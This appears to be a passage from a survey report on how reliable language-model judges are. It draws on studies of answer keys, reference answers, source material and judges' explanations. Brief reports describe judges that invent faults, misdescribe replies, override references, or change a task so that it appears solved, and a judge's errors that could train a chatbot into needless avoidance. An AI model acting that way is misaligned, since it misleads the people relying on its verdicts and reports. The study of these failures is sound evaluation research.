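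Errors about single answers did less harm. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The grader's knowledge did not carry over much either. One method used no outside grader and rewarded the model for giving the answer it had given most often in 32 attempts before training. Training with an answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, corrected only about one more answer in 100 than this method did. The method scored almost as well as training with the answer key, and Llama trained this way refused only 11% of the questions about capitals of former states.

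These experiments used short factual questions and small models, so it is unclear whether the same effect occurs in dialogue. Yue and Vance tried one task that involved refusing requests, but the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so the task could not show whether the effect extends to dialogue. If it does, a chatbot might learn to avoid a subject because its judge was slightly unsure about it, and the judge could still rate its conversations as suitably cautious.

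### How far stronger judges help

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 could probably answer many of the finance questions it missed. Yue and Vance's results also favour stronger judges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked well without a raised threshold, and the models trained with it as judge did not refuse any questions about former states whose capitals they had known. But a more capable judge helps less when the answer depends on records it has not seen.

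Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested this with 755 questions about experimental solar cells. The questions asked for facts such as the median result for a group of devices or a trend over several years. The researchers computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records, so the answer key did not depend on anyone's opinion. Six systems built on the model Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The answers were single replies, not dialogues.

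| Judge | Answer key in the prompt | Kappa with the correct verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

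Without the key, Opus 5.5 was far more accurate than the two small judges, which were close to chance. It was more often too harsh than too generous, as one would expect of a judge that accepts only what it can confirm.

Even so, about 38% of the answers that Opus 5.5 accepted were wrong. Correct answers made up 20.4% of the total, and it accepted 69.3% of them. Wrong answers made up the other 79.6%, and it accepted 11.1% of them. Accepted correct answers were therefore 14.1% of the total, and accepted wrong ones were 8.8%. Its estimate of overall accuracy, 23.0%, was close to the true 20.4% because the correct answers it rejected partly offset the wrong ones it accepted. A developer who checked only this estimate would have thought the judge much more reliable than it was.

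The type of question also mattered. When the answers compared two materials or described a trend over several years, Opus 5.5 without the key did about as well as chance, with a kappa of 0.09 or less. With the key, its kappa was at least 0.90. A judge cannot recall a statistic that was unpublished until the researchers computed it, and it cannot work out the statistic by reasoning without the records.

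Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward the best system, which answered by querying the database of device records. That system was right 52.6% of the time, but Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%. It accepted only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched the text of articles. A figure from a wrong database query looks as precise as one from a correct query. In one case, the query computed an average when the question asked for a median, and a reply that gives only the result doesn't reveal that error.

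Without the answer key, both small judges wrongly gave first place to the system that answered from memory alone, which was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had written all the answers, so self-preference could account for some of these errors. Its answers from memory also reflect what it learned in training, and the same information would make it likely to accept them as a judge.

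### Questions at the edge of the judge's ability

Developers most need good judges for questions that current models often get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot show which one is better. On those questions, the judge is likely to have the same weaknesses as the candidate. Suppose a judge and a candidate each get 50 questions wrong out of 1,000, and 40 of these are the same questions with the same mistakes. If the judge compares replies with its own answers, it accepts 40 of the candidate's 50 wrong replies (80%) and rejects 10 right ones. Its verdicts are still correct 95% of the time, but the candidate's measured accuracy is 98% instead of 95%.

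If both models then improve until each gets only 25 questions wrong, with 20 of those questions missed by both, the judge's verdicts are correct 97.5% of the time, but it still accepts 80% of the wrong replies. Over-acceptance in this example depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap, and improving the models does not necessarily reduce that overlap.

Using a judge from another developer may help less than one would hope. Yue and Vance compared four judges, each from a different laboratory. When one judge rejected a right answer to a trivia question, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The judges were fairly small models used with a strict threshold, so the overlap may differ for the strongest models or for wrong answers that judges accept.

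A judge can do better than the example suggests when an answer is easier to check than to find. A judge that cannot solve an equation may still be able to check a candidate's solution by substituting it into the equation. This may partly explain why GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did better than chance on the questions they had missed, with pairwise kappas of 0.30 and 0.39. But to check an answer about a ferry company's deadline, the judge has to know the deadline.

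A developer also needs to know which questions the judge cannot answer, which is hard to find out without an answer key. The developer can have the judge answer each question many times and distrust its verdict when the answers differ. Like repeated grading, this misses mistakes the judge makes consistently. On one set of trivia questions, Yue and Vance found that when 29 of Qwen 2.5 7B's 32 answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was right only about half the time.

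## Invented evidence and invented faults in judges' explanations

Developers may rely on a judge's explanation to find out what was wrong with a reply. Because a correct verdict can come with a false explanation, the explanation needs its own test. The ferry conversation, in which car check-in really closes 60 minutes before the 22:00 departure, can illustrate four kinds of error:

| Error in the explanation | Check-in time in the reply | Verdict | The judge's reason |
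|---|---|---|---|
| Invented support for a wrong answer | 30 minutes before | Correct | The company's timetable confirms this (the prompt contains no timetable) |
| Invented fault in a good answer | 60 minutes before | Incorrect | The company now closes check-in 90 minutes before |
| Misdescription of the reply | 30 minutes before | Correct | The assistant sensibly told the user to arrive by 21:00 (it said 21:30) |
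| Right verdict for a wrong reason | 30 minutes before | Incorrect | The assistant should have asked for a booking number |

The healthcare review by Li and colleagues lists misdescribing replies and inventing flaws among the known failures of judges. It also reports that judges sometimes alter the task. In a 2024 study of clinical trial design by Curran, Neehal and colleagues, a prototype judge built on GPT-4o "solved" matching problems by changing the problems. The review gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often these failures occur.

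*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives a real example of a right verdict for the wrong reasons. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred response B, mainly because response A never named the product, used hashtags and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but cited its "Under 100 Characters" label, emoji and clear separation of options. It never checked the lengths, so it might have accepted the same label on an advertisement that was too long. The larger model o3 did check them, and gave three of the experts' four reasons.

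Wang and colleagues then measured what share of the experts' reasons 19 models could reproduce, on tasks that included general conversation. The best models reproduced only about 40%. The share for o3-mini was almost half that of o3, although the two chose the better response about equally often. A low share does not mean that a judge invented anything, because each model could list only five reasons while the experts sometimes gave seven, and a judge may have had good reasons that the experts left out. *Judging the Justification* (2026) avoids the latter problem by training judges to give valid, well-supported reasons, whether or not they match a reference explanation.

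Training that rewards only correct verdicts can make a judge's explanations worse. Wang and colleagues found that the share of expert reasons fell during such training. When they rewarded a judge only if both its verdict and its reasons were right, the share rose from 25% to 37%.

### Planting a known error

A more direct test is to put a known error into an answer and check whether the judge's explanation names it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* with 2,092 questions on medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge. Each question had a correct answer and a flawed one written by GPT-4o. The flaw was an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, a cautious claim turned into an absolute one, or a missing condition, such as a warning about who should not take a drug.

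Seven judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose which answer was better and explained their choice in two to four sentences. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the planted error and marked whether the explanation named it. An explanation failed if it only called one answer "more accurate" or if it named a different error.

The researchers checked 100 explanations of correct verdicts from each of seven judges. A model marked 622 of the 700 explanations as naming the planted error. A person reviewed the other 78 and decided that 10 of them also named it. The remaining 68, about one in ten, missed the error. The reviewer could see the model's marks, which may have made the reviewer more likely to agree with them.

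An explanation could fail by being vague without containing anything false, so this figure is not a rate of invention. The correct answer also always came first in the comparisons used for this check, so a judge that favoured the first answer could be right without finding the error. The check excluded wrong verdicts, where a judge would invent support for a wrong answer.

On harder questions, judges may more often reach a correct verdict without explaining it well. On the 245 questions that at least one judge got wrong, the share of correct verdicts with a good explanation ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But these percentages appear to come from only 9 and 12 explanations respectively, and Li, Liu and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

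Missing conditions were difficult for both the best judge and the model that checked the explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest overall accuracy on the same 245 questions, chose the correct answer 92% of the time when the flaw was an invented fact, but only 59% when it was a missing condition. Missing conditions also accounted for 6 of the 10 explanations that the checking model wrongly failed. The dietitian who noticed that an answer lacked a warning for people with diabetes had found a missing condition.

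### Objections to correct answers

A planted-error test can't measure how many faults a judge invents, because an explanation passes if it names the planted error, even when it adds several false complaints. To count invented faults, researchers need answers they know are correct.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Newer RFCs sometimes replace older ones, and the publisher records these replacements. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote one wrong answer, which cited the replaced document, and three correct ones. Of the correct answers, one cited the new document, another cited the old document for a date before its replacement, and the third cited a different document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

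The judge had to choose a reason for each objection from a list that included "replaced", "content error" and "unsupported". It got credit for catching a wrong answer only if it objected that the cited document had been replaced. Without this rule, a judge could score well by objecting for an irrelevant reason.

When the judges had the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, they often objected to correct answers that cited the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 answers, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B to 19 each, and GPT-5.5 to 10. Only one objection, from GPT-5.5, was about whether the document was in force. All of Gemma's objections were in the category "content error".

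Of the figures in these studies, these come closest to a count of invented faults, but the wording of the questions may have inflated them. Each question used the old document's title, so a correct answer citing the new document could look mismatched. Shah and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused the objections but did not test it.

Requiring the right reason also changed scores on wrong answers when the judge had little evidence. In a pilot with 24 replacements, Gemini saw only the citation and objected to every wrong answer, but it gave the right reason for only 11. Counting any objection would have given it a perfect score. With both documents in the prompt, the two ways of scoring gave almost the same result.

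Even when a judge gives the right reason, it may be repeating a stock objection. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly objected to 42 of 48 wrong answers on the grounds that the document had been replaced. But it also wrongly objected to the document's status in 43 of the 48 correct answers about an earlier date, so it was probably objecting to old documents without comparing dates. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false objections to 5.

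### When the judge's record is incomplete

Shah and colleagues also tested how judges handle an incomplete record. They gave the judges a line from the publisher's record on whether the cited document was in force. When the line was right, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. They then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so the line listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The judges could still infer each replacement from the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents.

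The table shows how many of these 24 wrong answers each judge caught for the right reason.

| Judge | Documents only | Line reading "in force" | Line reading "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

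Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Even when the record said "no replacement recorded", which was true, the judges missed most of the answers they had caught from the documents alone. With the "in force" line, they missed 77 answers in total and passed 75 of them without objection.

The warning helped three of the four judges, but it also brought back false objections. When the record listed the 48 documents that had only been updated as in force, GPT-5.5 objected to none of them. With the warning, it called 8 of them invalid, the same number as with no record. The warning seems to have made the judges rely on the documents again instead of weighing them against the record.

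A judge that raises no objection may still have detected a problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the "in force" test after adding a reason to the list that judges could choose when the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 wrong answers, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. The original list had hidden many conflicts that at least Gemini could report. Developers who give a judge outside material should therefore let it report that the material conflicts with other evidence.

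### Using critiques to improve answers

If a judge's criticisms are accurate, a model should be able to use them to improve its answer. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of its JETTS benchmark. Six judges criticised answers to maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. The model that had written each answer could revise it up to nine times, and the judge then picked the best version.

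Revision did not reliably help. The researchers compared it with two simpler methods: keeping the model's first answer, and having the judge pick the best of ten separate answers. On a scale where 1 means that revision matched the better of these methods, the judges' averages ranged from 0.94 to just under 1. The judges often ended up picking the original answer.

Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 of the revisions and found two common problems. Judges gave wrong answers high scores because the answers were easy to follow, so nothing prompted the model to correct them. Judges also criticised small points of style in correct answers, and some of the resulting revisions made those answers wrong. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each problem occurred. Their judges were older, small or medium-sized models, and some revisions may have failed because the revising model applied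 good advice badly.

### What a plausible explanation is worth

An explanation for a wrong verdict usually reads as a coherent argument for it. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences between pairs of replies in seven languages, including replies to dialogue-style requests. They gave readers 390 explanations by judges, without the requests or the replies, and asked which reply each explanation favoured. When the judge disagreed with the human preference, readers could identify the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations, and only 2% pointed to the reply the human had preferred.

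A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. Each human preference came from a single annotator, though a second person reviewed it, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible. The study shows that bad verdicts come with consistent explanations, but it does not show how many of those explanations contain invented claims, because the readers did not check whether they were true.

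Explanations also may not show how the judge reached its verdict. An explanation written before the verdict can influence it, but the judge may already favour one reply and produce reasons to fit. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges with and without a written explanation. On its harder comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B often became much less consistent without an explanation, while a few stronger judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. This suggests that only some judges need the explanation to reach a stable verdict.

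Mikhailov and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from asking judges for explanations. When a judge rated all five qualities of a reply in one call, explanations raised the average agreement score with people by 1.4 points out of 100. Most of this gain came from three weak judges that often failed to give a usable verdict, and six of the other nine did worse with explanations. When each quality had a separate call, explanations lowered the average by 1.5 points, with the largest drop, 4.6 points, for truthfulness.

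The incomplete record shows that a judge's explanation can omit something that determined its verdict. Adding one line to the prompt made Gemini pass, without comment, 22 wrong answers that it had caught before. A developer can learn what influenced a verdict by changing one part of the prompt and running the judge again, as Shah and colleagues did.

There is little evidence on whole conversations. The data used by Wang and colleagues and by Mikhailov and colleagues include conversational requests, but the judges compared single replies, and neither study counted invented faults. Tang and colleagues tested judges on multi-turn conversations with planted flaws, but measuring invented faults would also require counting a judge's objections to conversations without flaws. A judge has more to misdescribe in a long transcript, so error rates measured on single answers could be too low for dialogue.

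A specific claim in an explanation can still be useful, because a developer can check it however the judge arrived at it. If the judge must quote the assistant's words, a program can search the transcript for the quotation. This would expose the false claim that the assistant said to arrive by 21:00. But the developer would need the ferry company's timetable to check a claim that it confirms the 30-minute limit.

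## Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer lets the judge compare a reply with a known answer instead of solving the question itself. In the question about leased telephones, for example, the judge only has to check whether the reply gives an expense of $7,875. Krumdick and colleagues think this is probably why a small judge with good references could match or outperform a large judge without them.

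In an early test of this method, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) had three models answer 100 questions from each of three question sets and then grade all the answers using reference answers. The models could grade answers correctly even when they had answered the question wrong themselves. Their agreement with the majority verdict of three people ranged from a kappa of 0.63 to 0.93. The test used single questions rather than dialogues.

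Comparing a reply with a reference still takes some understanding. Krumdick and colleagues tested simple programs that were given a correct and an incorrect reply and chose the one more similar to the human-written reference. The word-overlap metrics BLEU and ROUGE had kappas of 0.02 and 0.26. Embedding models, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, reached at most 0.38. With the same references, the weakest judge had a kappa of 0.50 and the best had 0.87. Similarity is a poor guide here because a wrong solution can differ from the right one in only a few figures.

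A reference helps most when it is correct and complete, the judge follows it, and the question has only one right answer.

### Wrong references

MT-Bench comes with reference answers for its maths and reasoning questions, which GPT-4 wrote. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

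area = ½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |0 − 3 − 3| = 3

The MT-Bench reference has +3 in place of the first −3, so the terms cancel and the area comes to 0. Its conclusion is that the three points lie on a line. A judge that relied on this reference would mark the correct answer, 3, as wrong.

To measure how much such errors matter, the researchers gave judges several kinds of reference answers for the same questions. They used only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that they could include its answers among them.

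| Reference in the judge's prompt | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the human references and the confirmed GPT-4o references was not statistically significant. A developer could therefore have a model draft the references and pay people only to check them, which is usually faster than writing them. This works only for questions the model can answer, so people would still have to write references for the hardest ones.

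Judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none, while an unrelated reference made little difference. The wrong references kept the style of the originals but changed the final answer, and judges given them rejected most of the correct replies. They also rejected most of the incorrect replies, since a wrong reply seldom contains the same mistake as a wrong reference. A developer who saw only the scores might attribute them to hard questions instead of wrong references.

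### Judges that do not follow the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts the judge's own knowledge in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took about 3,450 factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one. In a random swap, the false answer came from another question and was the same type as the original, such as a number or a person. For example, the reference for the number of University of California schools changed from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

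For each question, GPT-4o wrote one reply that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the false reference. The judge graded both replies twice, once against each reference. It was supposed to accept a reply only if it matched the reference in the prompt, whatever the truth was. The main measure is

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

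The gap would be 0 for a judge that followed every reference and 100 points for one that ignored the references and graded only on whether the answers were true. The table shows the gaps for all 13 judges on SciQ, a set of school science questions, and on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | NQ-Open, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
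| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 49.3 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 9.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.3 | 16.5 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 40.0 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
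| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Judges with similar gaps could fail in different ways. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the replies that matched the false reference, but rejected 86% of the true replies that contradicted it. It seems to have required a reply to be both true and consistent with the reference. The small reasoning version of Qwen3 instead accepted 93% of the replies that matched the false reference and 76% of the true replies that contradicted it.

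Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' own knowledge, and three further results support this. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the original reference with the judge's own, different answer. Gaps were larger when the false answer was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson, than when it was an obscure one. They were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. A judge will therefore probably follow the reference on a question such as when a small ferry company closes check-in, if it has no firm answer of its own.

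Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference reduced its gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random swaps, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason before its verdict reduced the gap to 17.8 with plausible swaps but raised it to 66.2 with random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had openly overridden the reference. In one case, the reference and the reply both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the reply incorrect.

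Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem "does not vanish with increased evaluator capacity". Their figures support this only for model size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap on SciQ rose from 42.3 points for the smallest model to 57.6 for the largest. But GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points, compared with 48.7 for GPT-4o, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. So some more capable judges follow references much better. Reasoning alone was not enough, since the 4B reasoning model still lost 40.0 points, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways to tell what caused the improvement. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may well have little trouble with this test.

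Random swaps probably exaggerate the problem, because few developers would write a reference that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. Real mistakes are more often believable, and most judges lost fewer than 20 points on plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering and note that dialogue may be different.

### When a judge should overrule the reference

In the swapped-reference test, overruling the reference is always a mistake, because the judge's task is to compare. But a judge that overruled the MT-Bench reference and accepted 3 as the area of the triangle would be right about the answer. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o overrule incorrect references several times, although its prompt described the reference as always correct. In one case, the definitions of an annuity and an IRA, an American retirement account, were swapped in the edited reference. GPT-4o pointed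 out the error and accepted the candidate's correct explanation.

Overruling the reference makes the verdicts more accurate only if the judge is right more often than the reference. Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly and its errors are unrelated to those in the references. If 95% of the references are correct, the reference is right and the judge wrong on 19% of questions (0.95 × 0.20), while the judge is right and the reference wrong on 4% (0.05 × 0.80), so the judge should defer to the reference. If only 62.5% of the references are correct, as for the 40 MT-Bench questions, those figures become 12.5% and 30%, and the judge should use its own answer.

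A judge and a reference can both be right if they rest on different readings of the question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a reference for each question. The only error concerned the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" In the dataset, this means who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate's reply stated that it was treating the question as one about the characters, and answered that question correctly. The judge ignored the reference and accepted the reply. In a real conversation, the user could have explained what they meant.

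Overruling the reference is clearly an error when the developer chose it because it differs from common knowledge. If the ferry company has just moved its deadline from 30 minutes to 60, a judge trained on the old rule must not apply it. The same is true when the reference gives a company's own policies or facts from a fictional story.

When a judge overrules the reference, its scores also become hard to interpret, because some replies pass for matching the reference and others for matching the judge's beliefs. Krumdick and colleagues used a better rule with their human graders, telling them to grade as if the reference were correct and to record any errors in it in their notes. A judge could do the same if its output had a separate field for objections, although most of the judges in Shah and colleagues' test seldom used such an option. A person could then review the disputed references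 and correct any errors before the next run.

### References that leave out correct answers

A correct reference can still lead to wrong verdicts if it omits other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured this on short factual questions, not dialogue. On 624 answers, a judge that compared each answer with a list of references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. Incomplete lists caused most of the wrong rejections. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

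They then took answers from an existing collection whose labels record whether each answer agreed with the references. Two people looked up the facts for 400 of these answers without seeing the references. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were in fact correct, and about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

Two of the examples show how this happens. For the largest city in Ohio, the references were variants of "Cleveland", including a misspelling, but Columbus is now larger. For the Australian home of the comic character Dame Edna Everage, the references were Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the candidate answered "Melbourne". The judge gave both answers 0.

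An answer can also be more precise than the reference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded answers to Korean legal questions against official answers, which were often short. It agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and when it was wrong, it had mostly rejected good answers. It tended to mark an answer down for including details the official answer lacked.

Nearly all of these errors go in the same direction, and they matter most when one candidate has more recent knowledge than the references or tends to give fuller answers. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot could then choose the worse one.

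Feng and colleagues show how one-sided errors can lead to a bad decision. A developer may have a chatbot withhold any answer whose estimated chance of being correct is too low, and can calculate that chance using several rules. The researchers chose rules using labels from exact matching, a cruder method than a judge that accepts an answer only if it has the same words as a reference. Exact matching had rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. With a cut-off of 0.8, the chosen rules let through 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the model's own stated confidence did, and blocked only 8 more wrong ones. When the researchers repeated the test on new questions, the harm was smaller and could have been due to chance.

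Adding more references does not always solve the problem. *CLEV* (2025) describes a method that puts every accepted answer into the prompt, but judges had difficulty with the long lists, especially on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Nobody can list every acceptable wording in advance, and lists also go out of date.

Feng and colleagues instead propose a grader called FactForm, which treats a match and a mismatch differently:

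1. If the answer matches a reference, it gets full marks unless it also contains a false statement about what the question asked.
2. If it does not match, the judge compares it with a short note of facts from Wikipedia. The program writes this note from the question alone, so the answer cannot influence which facts it contains.
3. If the answer is simply different from the references and the note does not settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge.

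The researchers compared FactForm with a judge that had only the references and returned a plain verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, FactForm reduced the average error on correct answers from 0.198 to 0.082, but raised it on wrong answers from 0.027 to 0.073. In one case where FactForm accepted a wrong answer, the question asked which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength means a gale. The reference was 8 and the candidate answered 9, but the note loosely described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9.

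The extra step is most useful when the references are poor. On answers that the original labels marked correct, the judge given only the references made fewer errors than FactForm, which also cost about four times as much per answer. When the researchers used GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's overall error was no longer lower than that of the simpler judges. A developer with current, complete references has little reason to add the extra step.

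Even with a complete reference answer, a judge needs instructions on which differences from it matter. One question in Badshah and Sajjad's test asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the moon. The candidate wrote "one small step for man", and the reference had "for a man". The human graders accepted the answer, but the judges rejected it. The rejection was defensible because the question asked for the exact words, but the same strictness would be unreasonable for a question about who first walked on the moon.

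### Questions with many good answers

A reference is most useful when it contains the only acceptable answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, again outside dialogue. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It was 0.645 when the judge had no supporting material, 0.852 with the relevant source passage and 0.919 with the reference answer. Accuracy was highest with the reference partly because the correct answers repeated it. But a reference summary did not help a judge check another summary of the same article, because an accurate summary can include different facts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference can do harm when it is only one of many acceptable outputs.

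Most replies in open-ended dialogue can differ from a reference answer and still be reasonable. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to write hundreds of conversations, then had language models write the next turn at each point. People rated how closely the content of each model's turn matched the writer's, and separately whether the turn was a reasonable continuation. In one conversation, a user with a broken printer asks how to check whether it is the default printer. The writer's reply names the right menus on Windows and Mac. The model's reply gives the same menus with more detailed steps, then asks whether the user has restarted the printer. One rater gave it 3 out of 5 for matching content but called it reasonable. A judge that graded by similarity to the writer's reply would have marked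 it down.

The raters also had trouble judging which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers asked only for a yes or no on whether a reply was reasonable. A reference answer cannot make the comparison much easier, because it gives one reasonable reply without showing how much another can differ from it and still be reasonable.

The best evidence that references can help with open replies comes from *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Eleven judges chose the better of two replies in five datasets, with GPT-4o's replies as the references. The best prompt told the judges to check facts against the reference and to treat it as an example of a successful reply. With that prompt, they agreed with people 79.1% of the time, compared with 71% to 74% for prompts without a reference. The instructions also mattered, since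 prompts that included the same references but said little about how to use them reached only 74.0% and 74.8%.

The benefit is less clear for dialogue than on average. On MT-Bench, the only one of the five sets with multi-turn conversations, the best prompt with a reference reached 76.7% and the best without one reached 76.5%. The gains were larger on tasks with precise instructions, where fewer replies are acceptable. All 11 judges were weaker than GPT-4o, so they may have benefited mainly from its knowledge. The prompt also discouraged content that went beyond the reference, which could penalise a good reply that took a different approach.

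Reference answers are also harder to write for conversations, because what counts as a good reply depends on what came before. Krumdick and colleagues could write references for second turns because their users asked the same second question whatever the candidate had said. A real user reacts to the first reply, so a reference written in advance may answer a question the user no longer has. Subasic and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the writer's version of the conversation so far. Their references therefore fit the conversation, but the method cannot show how a chatbot handles the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

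A developer can still use references for the factual turns of a conversation. In the ferry example, the question about check-in has one right answer, so the reference can be a single sentence saying that check-in closes 60 minutes before departure. It should not be a complete model reply, because the judge might then mark down an assistant that worded its answer differently or left out the remark about Friday queues. The packing list needs no reference. If the reference listed a warm jacket, earplugs and snacks, a reply that suggested a blanket, a phone charger and seasickness tablets could be just as useful without matching any of it.

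## Giving the judge the source material

Many user messages have no single right reply, but any reply still has to agree with some document, such as a company's policy or the passages a chatbot looked up before replying. A judge with this source material can check a reply against it without a reference answer. But a reply that matches its source can still be false if the source is wrong, out of date or about something else.

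### Why a better judge cannot replace the source

When asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, the assistant replied that its three passages did not settle the question, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The same reply would have been right if the passages had not mentioned cost. A judge that sees only the reply cannot tell these two cases apart, as with the ferry transcripts from before and after the deadline changed.

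If 30% of such replies are wrong, the judge does best by accepting all of them. This makes it right 70% of the time, but it catches none of the errors, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the chance level. A more capable judge faces the same limit. Kumar and colleagues relate this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that no analysis of a message can recover information the message didn't contain. The judge's knowledge from training might include typical building costs, but not what these three passages contained.

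Kumar and colleagues gave three judges the same answers with and without the source. One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports each claim. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and from 0.775 to 0.795 with them.

Another test used RAGTruth, the dataset that contains the second-floor question. Annotators had marked the errors in each answer, and the judges had to quote those errors. The table shows F1, which here combines the share of the marked text that a judge quoted with the share of its quotations that annotators had marked.

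| Judge | F1 without the passages | F1 with the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the passages, far below the 0.336 Gemini 2.5 Flash scored with them, although Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much per token. Capability mattered more when both judges had the passages, with Opus's lead growing from 0.02 to 0.14, so a developer gets more from an expensive judge by also giving it the source.

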